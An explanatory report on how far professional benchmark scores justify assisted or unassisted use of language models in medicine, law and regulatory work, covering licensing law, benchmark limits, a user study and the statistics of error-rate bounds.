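# Deploying language models in regulated professions: what benchmark results justify for assisted and unassisted use

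## What is a regulated profession, and what separates assisted from unassisted use?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Assistants built on such models answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. People in medicine, law and finance use them in their daily work, and many of those people need a licence to practise. Language models now score highly on professional examinations and on tests that researchers have built from professional tasks, so employers and regulators have to decide how much of the work a model can do and whether someone with the right qualification must check the result first. The answer depends partly on what a licence is for, since passing the examination is only one of the conditions that a licensed person meets.

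### Why the law reserves some work

In this report, a regulated profession is an occupation that the law restricts to people who hold a licence or registration and answer to a professional body. Doctors, pharmacists and lawyers are examples. The EU and UK legal definitions are broader. Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/36/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a profession is regulated if law or administrative rules require specific qualifications to take it up, pursue it or use its title. The United Kingdom's *Professional Qualifications Act 2022* similarly covers professions where legislation makes the right to practise depend on certain qualifications or experience, sometimes with an alternative condition. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the UK has over 200 regulated professions, under more than 80 regulators. *Evaluating national regulations on access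 to professions* (European Commission, 2013) reported an average of 157 per EU member state, with more than 40% of the EU total in health.

*Directive (EU) 2018/958 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) distinguishes two forms the restriction can take. Only qualified members of the profession may perform a reserved activity. A protected title, such as "architect" in the UK, restricts only the use of the name, so others may do the same work without using it. In the UK, a chatbot that sketches a house therefore does no work reserved for architects, but one that prescribes a drug performs a reserved activity.

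Under the 2018 directive, the case for reserving work to qualified professionals starts with the gap in knowledge between professionals and their clients. A patient cannot try out a treatment before having it, and someone with a serious illness has usually never had it before, so experience teaches little about whether the doctor was any good. This gap alone does not justify reserving the work. If the risk stays with a client who can reasonably choose between a qualified provider and an unqualified one, governments are directed towards lighter measures, such as protecting the title or keeping a register. They can consider reserving activities when errors could seriously harm public health or another public interest. Harm to people other than the client also counts. The European Commission gives the example of company audits, where the company pays the auditor but investors rely on the accounts.

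Some person or company must also be answerable for the output. *Beyond Automation* (2025), a paper on generative AI and work, argues that fully autonomous systems are incompatible with medicine and law because nobody can punish or sanction a machine, or call it before a review board. Machines can't be held to account in these ways, but this alone doesn't rule out autonomous systems. A court can still order the company that runs the machine to pay, and a regulator can still pursue the person who approved its use. Whether that person must also read each answer before it takes effect is a separate question, which depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much damage a wrong one does.

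The case for licensing is also disputed. The European Commission cites several studies that found no correlation between regulation and the quality of a service, and others that found higher wages in regulated occupations, with a risk of higher prices for clients. Technology may also widen or narrow the gap in knowledge between professionals and clients, and the European Union requires governments to take that into account when they write new rules for a profession. Language models plausibly do both, since they can explain a contract to someone who could not have understood it alone, but they also write in a professional manner whether or not they are right. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on questions about European law and found that 99.2% of judgments on tone were passes. The least accurate assistant fully answered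 fewer than two thirds of the questions, but its writing was about as polished as the others'. Clients can therefore no longer treat fluent, careful prose as a sign of competence.

### Regulatory work

Regulatory work means finding, interpreting and applying rules, and preparing or assessing the documents that rules require, in a company or an authority. Much of it happens outside the regulated professions. Staff who assemble an application to sell a new medicine work in "regulatory affairs", and those who check that a bank or a gas supplier follows the law work in "compliance". Often neither group needs a licence, though a lawyer who does the same work has one. These staff answer to their employer, which answers to an authority.

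The European Commission reasons that regulation may be a necessary safeguard where most practitioners are self-employed, but that an employer can check the competence of its own staff and is responsible when something goes wrong. France does not regulate engineers, 95% of whom are employees. The same reasoning is a rationale for leaving regulatory affairs unlicensed, but the stakes are still high. Virgolin and colleagues point out that regulatory mistakes in medicines and medical devices can delay treatment and harm patients. The "qualified person" who checks a model's output in regulatory work may therefore be a licensed lawyer or a competent employee without a licence.

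### Benchmarks, retrieval and fine-tuning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Virgolin and colleagues built one with 110 open questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. For each question, an expert wrote up to five criteria for what a correct answer must contain, and a second language model marks each criterion as met or unmet.

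Developers have two common ways to fit a general model to a field. Retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval) fetches passages from a chosen body of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. One comparison system in the AI Act benchmark worked this way, with five excerpts from the Act placed before each question. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples from the intended field, whereas retrieval changes only the model's input.

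A benchmark score describes a model's answer but not who, if anyone, will read it. For this reason, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems that carry out tasks, concludes that capability tests are insufficient on their own and that evaluators should also measure how much user involvement a system requires.

### One compliance question, five degrees of use

One of the harder questions in the AI Act benchmark concerns a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system from a vendor, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The task is to identify which parts of the Act classify the system and the company, and to decide whether the contractor needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights.

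Under the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, a good answer covered several points. Article 6 and point 2 of Annex III determine whether the system is "high-risk". Article 25 determines whether the contractor is a "provider" (the party responsible for the system as a product) as well as a "deployer" (the party that uses it). Article 16 contains the provider's duties, and Article 26 contains the deployer's. The impact assessment does not apply to this kind of use.

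Eight assistants answered the question twice, once directly and once at the end of a long conversation in which the user challenged the first reply. The marking model scored each answer three times. In 39 of the 48 judgments, the answer failed the criterion on the duties of providers and deployers. Even the assistant with the best overall score gave the provider's duties and left out the deployer's. A contractor that relied on that answer could overlook, for example, its duty to stop using a system that turns out to present a risk.

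How much this omission matters depends on the arrangement around the model. There are five broad possibilities.

| Degree of use | What happens | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The model writes a draft and a qualified person checks all of it | Assisted |
| Second opinion | A qualified person decides first, then the model comments | Assisted |
| Escalation | The model handles incoming cases and hands some to a qualified person | Assisted for the cases it hands over, unassisted for the rest |
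| Bounded autonomy | The model acts alone on a list of cases that people fixed in advance | Unassisted |
| General autonomy | The model acts alone on whatever arrives | Unassisted |

When the model is used for drafting, an engineer at the gas contractor raises the question and the compliance officer checks the model's draft against the Act. She can stop the error if she notices that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a false statement. She is accountable to the company, and the company is accountable to the authority that enforces the Act. If an outside lawyer had used the model to prepare the advice, the lawyer would be accountable to the client and also to a professional body.

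This checking takes time. Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 professionals in 2024 from fields including law and healthcare, and found that they treated all model output as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this "isn't improving efficiency" and only added to the auditing. The sample is small and the models are now old, but the complaint explains why organisations are tempted to have people check less.

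When the officer uses the model for a second opinion, she writes her own answer before she sees the model's. If she has included Article 26 and the model has omitted it, the omission does no damage unless it leads her to change her correct answer. If she has also forgotten Article 26, the model's answer will not help her notice the gap. She is still the person who can stop the error, and using the model does not change who is responsible.

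With escalation, the engineer instead asks the assistant directly, and it answers him if the case looks simple or passes the question to the compliance officer if it looks doubtful. If the assistant flags the gas question, the officer deals with it much as she would a draft. Otherwise, only the engineer reads the answer, and he asked because he did not know. The officer cannot correct an answer she has never seen. Her employer may well still blame her for the arrangement, but the company remains accountable to the authority.

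Under bounded autonomy, the company decides beforehand which questions the model may answer alone. Definitions would be an obvious choice, such as the same benchmark's easy item on how the Act defines "risk" (the combination of the probability and the severity of harm). The gas question has several legal steps and should not be on the list, but its last part looks like a simple yes-or-no query, so the model might be allowed to answer it if the list is loosely drawn. At that point nobody can intervene. The chance to prevent the error came earlier, when someone drew up the list and tested the model on it, and that person is the natural one to hold responsible within the company.

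Under general autonomy, the model is no longer restricted to the list. Suppose it takes any legal question and enters its answer in the contractor's register of duties, from which other software assigns tasks to staff. Nobody reads the entry before it takes effect, so an inspector could be the first to discover that duties are missing. The contractor probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Moffatt v Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

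### Where assisted use ends

Use of a model is assisted if a qualified person checks each output before it takes effect, and unassisted otherwise. A system that escalates only some cases to a person therefore involves both kinds of use. If two engineers question the same assistant on the same morning and the compliance officer reads only one of the answers before it goes out, that answer is assisted use and the other is unassisted.

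Papers on medical AI make much the same distinction. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which covers diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a clinician who reviews and endorses an output stays accountable for it. With "semi-autonomous" systems, staff may act on outputs without any mandatory review, typically because of workflow or infrastructure pressures. A busy clinic can therefore slip into unassisted use without anyone deciding to remove the doctor. The amount of work a model does is a poor guide to whether its use is assisted. On the three-level scale in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a model may plan the work, run specialised tools and present a finished diagnosis, and still sit at the middle level as long as a clinician remains in the loop. A system that calls for a human only in exceptional cases belongs to the top level, full autonomy,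 which the paper says no current medical system fully reaches.

A signature is also a poor guide to whether use is assisted. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which examines the shift in AI prescribing from supporting a clinician's judgment to replacing it (as in a pilot in Utah), predicts that autonomous systems will rarely run without "at least nominal clinician sign-off". But a doctor who signs a batch of prescriptions without reading them has checked none of them, so the use is unassisted even though a licensed professional's name is on each one. Later audits may improve the system for future patients, but they don't make the earlier use assisted, because those prescriptions took effect unchecked.

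The less people check a model's output, the harder it is to decide who is responsible for it. The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the UK's health and care regulators, commissioned a workshop in February 2026 at which the parties suggested as responsible included the professional who uses the AI, the employer, the developer and the regulator.

A member of the public who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, and acts on the reply, is also making general unassisted use of it. Only that person sees the answer and could stop an error, but they usually lack the knowledge to do so. Governments began licensing doctors because of this same gap in knowledge. No professional has taken on the case, so a professional body has nobody to discipline, and any harm falls first on the person who asked. This does not mean that the person would have been better off without the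 chatbot. The European Commission noted in 2013 that high fees for regulated services push people on low incomes towards do-it-yourself solutions, and for them the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all.

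## What does a high score on a professional benchmark show, and what does it leave out?

Arguments for reducing checks on a model's work usually start from a test score, and some of these scores are already perfect. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence, which offers AI tools to clinicians, scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). Three months later, the best model on a benchmark of whole legal assignments completed about a fifth of them to the standard set by the benchmark's designers. The two tests set different kinds of work and count success in different ways, and the difference between medicine and law probably explains little of the gap.

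### Examination questions

MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A question in this style might describe a pregnant woman with burning pain when she urinates, give her temperature and physical exam findings, and ask which of four antibiotics suits her best. One option is correct, so a computer can mark the answer, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

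Bar examinations in the United States include questions of the same form, with a short account of a dispute and four possible outcomes. LegalBench is a collection of short legal reasoning tasks. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest LegalBench score on 17 June 2026, at 88.6%, while three models that anyone can download scored between 79% and 81%.

### Open answers marked against a rubric

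In other benchmarks, as in the AI Act one, the model writes a free-form answer, and usually another model grades it against a rubric, the experts' list of criteria.

The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. A user might ask about a relative's chest pain over several messages, and the model might earn credit for telling them to call an ambulance at once. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review of medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 separate criteria for HealthBench and that OpenAI's o3 earned about 60% of the available credit.

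In April 2026 OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, a version of HealthBench that covers three kinds of tasks clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own models, so a score doesn't estimate how often a model answers ordinary clinical questions correctly.

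PRBench does something similar for law and finance. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, had 182 experts write 1,100 tasks based on questions their clients ask. In the first results, from late 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored highest, with 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest questions, the top scores fell to 0.39 and 0.37. All the models followed instructions well but handled uncertainty poorly, and they often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or hard-to-follow reasoning. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these weaknesses are probably more informative now than the scores.

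### Whole assignments

In the most demanding tests, the model receives a set of documents or a working computer system and must produce the finished work. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built one such test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). In one of its public tasks, a client is about to buy a company, and the model receives the target company's contracts and an internal memo. It must report on every clause that the sale could trigger, such as a supplier's right to end its contract if the company is sold.

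According to ClawdBytes (2026), a site that summarises AI news, Harvey marks this task against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents. The report passes only if it meets all 57. Harvey argues that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis before closing, or cause trouble afterwards. In Harvey's first results, published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, at 7.1%.

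The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which uses 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three language models mark each piece of work and check it against the source documents. A task scores zero if the work contains a "material hallucination", a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The table gives results for five models as of 3 December 2026, each at its highest effort setting.

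| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed in full | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (November) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 90.6% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The first column of figures shows loose correctness, the share of individual criteria that the model's work meets. The second shows strict correctness, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion, in this case with the added condition about hallucinations. Both columns describe the same documents, so it is accurate to report either that the leading legal model meets 94% of the criteria or that it fails four out of five tasks.

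In medicine, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The model works inside a copy of a hospital records system, where it has to find and interpret the relevant results, place orders or prescriptions, and write up the plan. Each task takes 27 operations on average. Task-specific programs then check the outcome. One check compares the stroke-risk score in the model's report with the score that follows from the patient's recorded diagnoses. Another looks in the records system for a statin prescription in the right dose range.

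In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks, the highest share of any model they tested, while the best downloadable model completed 19%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts at only 28% of the tasks. The 28% figure may matter more to a clinic, because a patient gets one attempt.

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers work products from 44 occupations. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a judge picks the better of two models' work without seeing the models' names, and a formula turns many such choices into a rating like a chess player's. This ranks the models well enough, but the top-rated model could still produce work that no employer would accept. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to GDPval choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks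 in eleven fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, including law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November 2026.

### How large is the gap between knowledge and practice?

People who doubt that examination scores carry over to practice often cite two score ranges from *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45–69% on tests of medical practice. The paper covers 39 benchmarks found in a literature search up to August 2025, and classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixed.

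The knowledge and practice ranges come from different models. The knowledge figures rest mainly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The practice figures come from o3-mini on DiagnosisArena (45.8%), o3 on HealthBench (60%) and Claude 3.5 on MedAgentBench (69.7%), a set of 300 tasks in a hospital records system. The practice figures also mix different units, counting correct diagnoses, rubric credit and completed tasks. The knowledge range is uncertain too, because the review's table of individual benchmarks gives 78.6% as the best MedQA score, while its introduction cites 96% for a later model. The reviewers report low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks, but others tend to omit this caveat when they quote the figures.

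The difficulty of DiagnosisArena is a further problem. It consists of hard cases from leading medical journals, and the review notes that practising physicians averaged 20% on them. A model that scored 45.8% on this test, which supplies the bottom of the "practice" range, therefore did more than twice as well as the physicians. The review's conclusion that autonomous deployment is not currently justifiable may well be right, but the two ranges are weak support for it.

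These scores are also out of date. Jin (2026) reported in *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска обошел GPT-5.6 Sol и всех остальных конкурентов* that xAI's Grok 4.6 reached 95.9% on MedAgentBench in August 2026. MedAgentBench, which already had the highest scores of the practice-based tests, is now nearly as saturated as the examinations. Liu and colleagues had already noted that most of its tasks are single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order.

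A fairer comparison uses the same model on both benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% on LegalBench and passed 14.2% of tasks on Artificial Analysis's first version of LAB at its launch. The marking rule plausibly accounts for much of that gap, since the later Claude Fable 5.2 met 91.0% of individual criteria on LAB yet passed only 7.2% of tasks. The models seem to apply most of their legal knowledge in the longer assignments, but they rarely complete one without a material error.

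In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks and tested whether models that rank higher on MedQA also rank higher on those tasks. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. The correlation between medical benchmarks was much higher, averaging 0.79. MedQA scores predicted performance fairly well for diagnosis, treatment and clinical knowledge, but much less well for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records.

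The true correlation with practice may be weaker than 0.59. Two thirds of the "clinical" evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and 16% drew on board examinations, so Kim and Yoon were partly correlating one examination with others. MedQA scores correlated more strongly with performance on tasks taken from board examinations than on case descriptions or patients' questions. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. Their study is still evidence that MedQA scores are informative, since a model that did better on the examination usually did better elsewhere too, at least while models' MedQA scores still differed. Once the leading models all score close to 100%, MedQA scores can no longer be used to compare them.

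### Why test scores overstate performance at work

Multiple-choice options make it easier for a model to answer correctly. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that can rule out two of them has even odds on the rest. A doctor has to think of the possibilities, and can also decide that there isn't enough information yet. The 2025 review found that only three of 18 knowledge benchmarks ever accept that as an answer. It also found that scores were 30 to 40 percentage points lower when models had to write a diagnosis themselves. Some of that drop must come from harder cases, as with DiagnosisArena, so it is an upper estimate of how much the options help.

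Test cases are also unusually complete. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) gives an example from a benchmark of medical calculations. The model must use a note about a 70-year-old man to calculate his HAS-BLED score, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. He gets one point each for his age, uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting tests and an earlier bleed, and the note rules out alcohol, aspirin and liver disease. GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 4, but a much smaller model did not. The note contains every fact the formula needs in one paragraph, whereas in a clinic those facts may be spread across several years of records, with some missing and others contradictory. Stanford HAI cites a review that found only 5% of evaluations of medical models used real patient data.

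A model's training data may also have included the test questions. Researchers released MedQA years ago, and developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, so a recent model could have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it reflects memory. Harvey and Artificial Analysis address this by keeping their test tasks private, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are realistic or the rubrics correct.

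Open-ended answers are hard to mark. Older automatic methods compare the model's wording with a reference answer's, and Stanford HAI warns that they can favour longer texts or a particular style. They can also miss a single wrong word that changes the clinical meaning, such as an added or missing "fever". One such measure scored six models of very different sizes within 0.07 of each other on ten of twelve open-ended benchmarks, so it probably failed to detect real differences between them.

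Rubrics are an improvement, but style still matters when researchers compare models with people. The Decoder notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. The physicians in the original HealthBench comparison did, which may explain part of the model's lead. Marking errors can also lower a model's score. When Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, ran LAB, it found that the markers needed to see tracked changes to judge a model's edits to a contract, and it had to fix how they read the files. The Stanford team saw some models lose marks for declining sensitive questions or ignoring the requested format.

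A high average score can hide serious errors. In the LAB table, Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model, but its work contains 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A buyer who looked only at that score would choose it over Astra for Law, which makes about one such error in every 33 tasks. Artificial Analysis added the hallucination check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer, but the check covers only one type of serious error. A missed deadline and a clumsy heading may each count as one failed criterion. A set of about 100 tasks is also unlikely to reveal a disastrous mistake that occurs once in several thousand cases.

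Finally, most tests don't require the model to ask questions. The 2025 review cites work in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to get the same kind of information through conversation. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models on doctors' requests that left things unstated and with patients who described their problems ambiguously. It found that even the strongest models were far from reliable as assistants, largely because of how they handled the interaction.

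### The Oxford study of members of the public

The clearest evidence of what happens when real people ask the questions comes from a randomised experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them everyday medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a terrible headache at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to that choice.

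Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. An answer counted as correctly identifying conditions if it named at least one from these four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

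The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later checked whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition in their conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

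Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants who used the models chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone but only roughly 69% of the time in conversation, largely because people left out relevant information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later.

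The larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of the conversations but in only about a third of participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance, as one would expect from people who lack medical knowledge.

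Two participants given the headache scenario show how much a small omission can matter. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said it had come on suddenly, which points to bleeding around the brain, and the model correctly told that person to seek emergency care. A doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache started, but the model told that person to lie down in a dark room.

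The researchers then checked whether ordinary benchmarks would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios with the results of the people who had used it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Memorised test questions can't explain the models' strong results when working alone, because the doctors had written the scenarios for the study, so the models had medical knowledge that didn't reach their users.

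Simulated patients were little better as predictors. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its results on individual scenarios bore no relationship to theirs. This is a problem for newer benchmarks that rely on simulated patients, including *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*

The participants in the experiment weren't ill, and each received £2.25. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search already works fairly well, so the results could differ for rare diseases. The experiment also provides little evidence about people who have no good alternative to the model, because it compared the model with a search engine and the NHS website.

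The study's age is the greatest source of uncertainty. All three models date from 2024, and no replication with the models of late 2026 seems to have appeared. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model might reduce the loss at the start of the conversation by asking how the headache began, and the loss at the end by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Both improvements are plausible, but a MedQA score would not measure either.

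### What newer benchmarks repair

Much of this criticism fits older tests better than recent ones. LAB and PhysicianBench offer no answer options, and the model must find the facts in many documents or a patient's record. Liu and colleagues check whether the right order exists in the records system, so the model gets no credit for only describing a prescription well. Private tasks limit memorisation. LAB requires every criterion to pass, so a good average can't hide an omission, and the hallucination check covers some of the worst errors.

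Scores on these tests are also still low enough to show progress. On the same version of LAB, the best result from OpenAI's general models rose from 8.6% in September 2026 to 15.0% in November, and OpenAI's legal model reached 20.8%. The 46% score on PhysicianBench dates from May and almost certainly understates what current models can do.

Part of the gap between benchmark tasks and professional work remains. PhysicianBench's instructions state the model's role, the steps required and the documents it should produce. In a surgery or a law office, nobody supplies that list, and noticing what needs doing is often a large part of the job. The tasks also end when the model delivers its work, so they don't measure whether a partner reads the report or whether a patient understands and follows the plan. The Oxford participants lost most of the information at this stage.

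Employers may also want things that no general benchmark measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. These tasks are a narrow sample, and none of Epoch's work needs a licence. But the result gives a law firm or hospital a reason to try a model on its own files before relying on the model's rank.

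### What a score can support

Benchmarks are good for comparing models when the test, its version and the settings are the same. Settings can change the score considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0% of LAB tasks at its highest effort setting, for $6.35 a task, and 8.1% at its medium setting, for $2.49. A firm that chose the model for its 15.0% score and then ran it at medium effort to save money would get results closer to 8.1%. Small differences deserve little weight, because with 120 tasks the gap between 15.0% and 13.3% is only two tasks.

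Low scores are often more informative than high ones. If a model can't calculate a bleeding risk when given every relevant fact, an organisation doesn't need a trial to know that it will struggle with a real patient record. A perfect score on the same question shows only that the model meets one of the requirements for that work. An organisation can therefore use examination-style tests to rule out weak models cheaply, provided it first checks that they failed because their answers were wrong and not because of formatting.

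Scores can also help decide what to trial and how. PRBench's results suggest watching how a model handles uncertainty. In PhysicianBench, the errors were spread across finding information, reasoning and carrying out actions, so a hospital that tested only the model's diagnoses would miss many of these errors. LAB's breakdown by field is less useful because it has only five tasks for each area of law, so a firm interested in tax work would need to add its own cases.

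The trial should also include the people who will use the system. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare. Those users would be patients with ordinary medical knowledge for a chatbot that advises patients, or the professionals who will check the drafts, working at their normal pace, for a drafting tool.

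## How does a test score translate into an error rate in practice?

Two of the assistants that Virgolin and colleagues tested on the EU AI Act each answered 98 of 110 questions fully correctly, a strict score of 89%. An error rate of about one answer in nine is therefore a reasonable first guess for practice, but a poor basis for planning a service, because the sample is small, people ask more than one question, some errors do far more harm than others, and real cases may be harder than the test. In assisted use, a reviewer will also correct some of the errors.

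### How precise is the score?

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants to know the generalised accuracy, which a sample of 110 questions can only estimate.

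A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits small tests. If p̂ is the observed share of right answers, n the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.891 and n = 110, the numerator is 0.908 ± 0.061 and the denominator is 1.035, so the interval runs from 81.9% to 93.6%. If testers drew many fresh sets of 110 similar questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% would contain the true accuracy. The error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. Four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval.

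The more familiar formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 83.3% to 94.9%. The difference is small at this score, but the familiar formula becomes unreliable near 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for 110 right answers out of 110 is 96.6% to 100%. In the paper's simulations of 100-question tests, the familiar "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

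Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 110 questions came from 22 case files, five to a file, and the model tended to get all five right or all five wrong. The test would then give little more information than a test of 22 questions, and the interval would be roughly 70% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters are too narrow.

Published ranges can also mislead. Virgolin and colleagues give one assistant's strict score as 90.0–90.9%, but that range comes from marking the same answers three times. It measures the marker's consistency and leaves out the much larger uncertainty from the choice of questions.

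### How many clean cases rule out a rare error?

Some errors should almost never happen, such as recommending a dose that could kill the patient. A model may well make no such error during a test, so testers need to know how much they can conclude from seeing none.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 250 cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

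Drug-safety staff use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in regulation and notes that it also applies to subgroups. For example, if a medical assistant makes no errors in 250 test cases but only 50 of them involve children, the upper bound on its error rate for children is 6%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, which is feasible with existing tests. For much rarer failures, the number of trials soon becomes impractical.

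A service with many users will encounter errors that its test missed. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases, a 250-case test has a 78% chance of showing no failures. At the same failure rate, a service that answers 100,000 questions a year would produce about 100 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that even when test questions resemble real ones, they are often orders of magnitude fewer.

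The bound also depends on whether the markers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. If markers catch only half of the serious errors, 250 answers with no recorded serious errors give a bound of 2.4%. Tests with fixed criteria can miss such errors. In the AI Act benchmark, an answer that meets every criterion but adds a false claim still counts as fully right.

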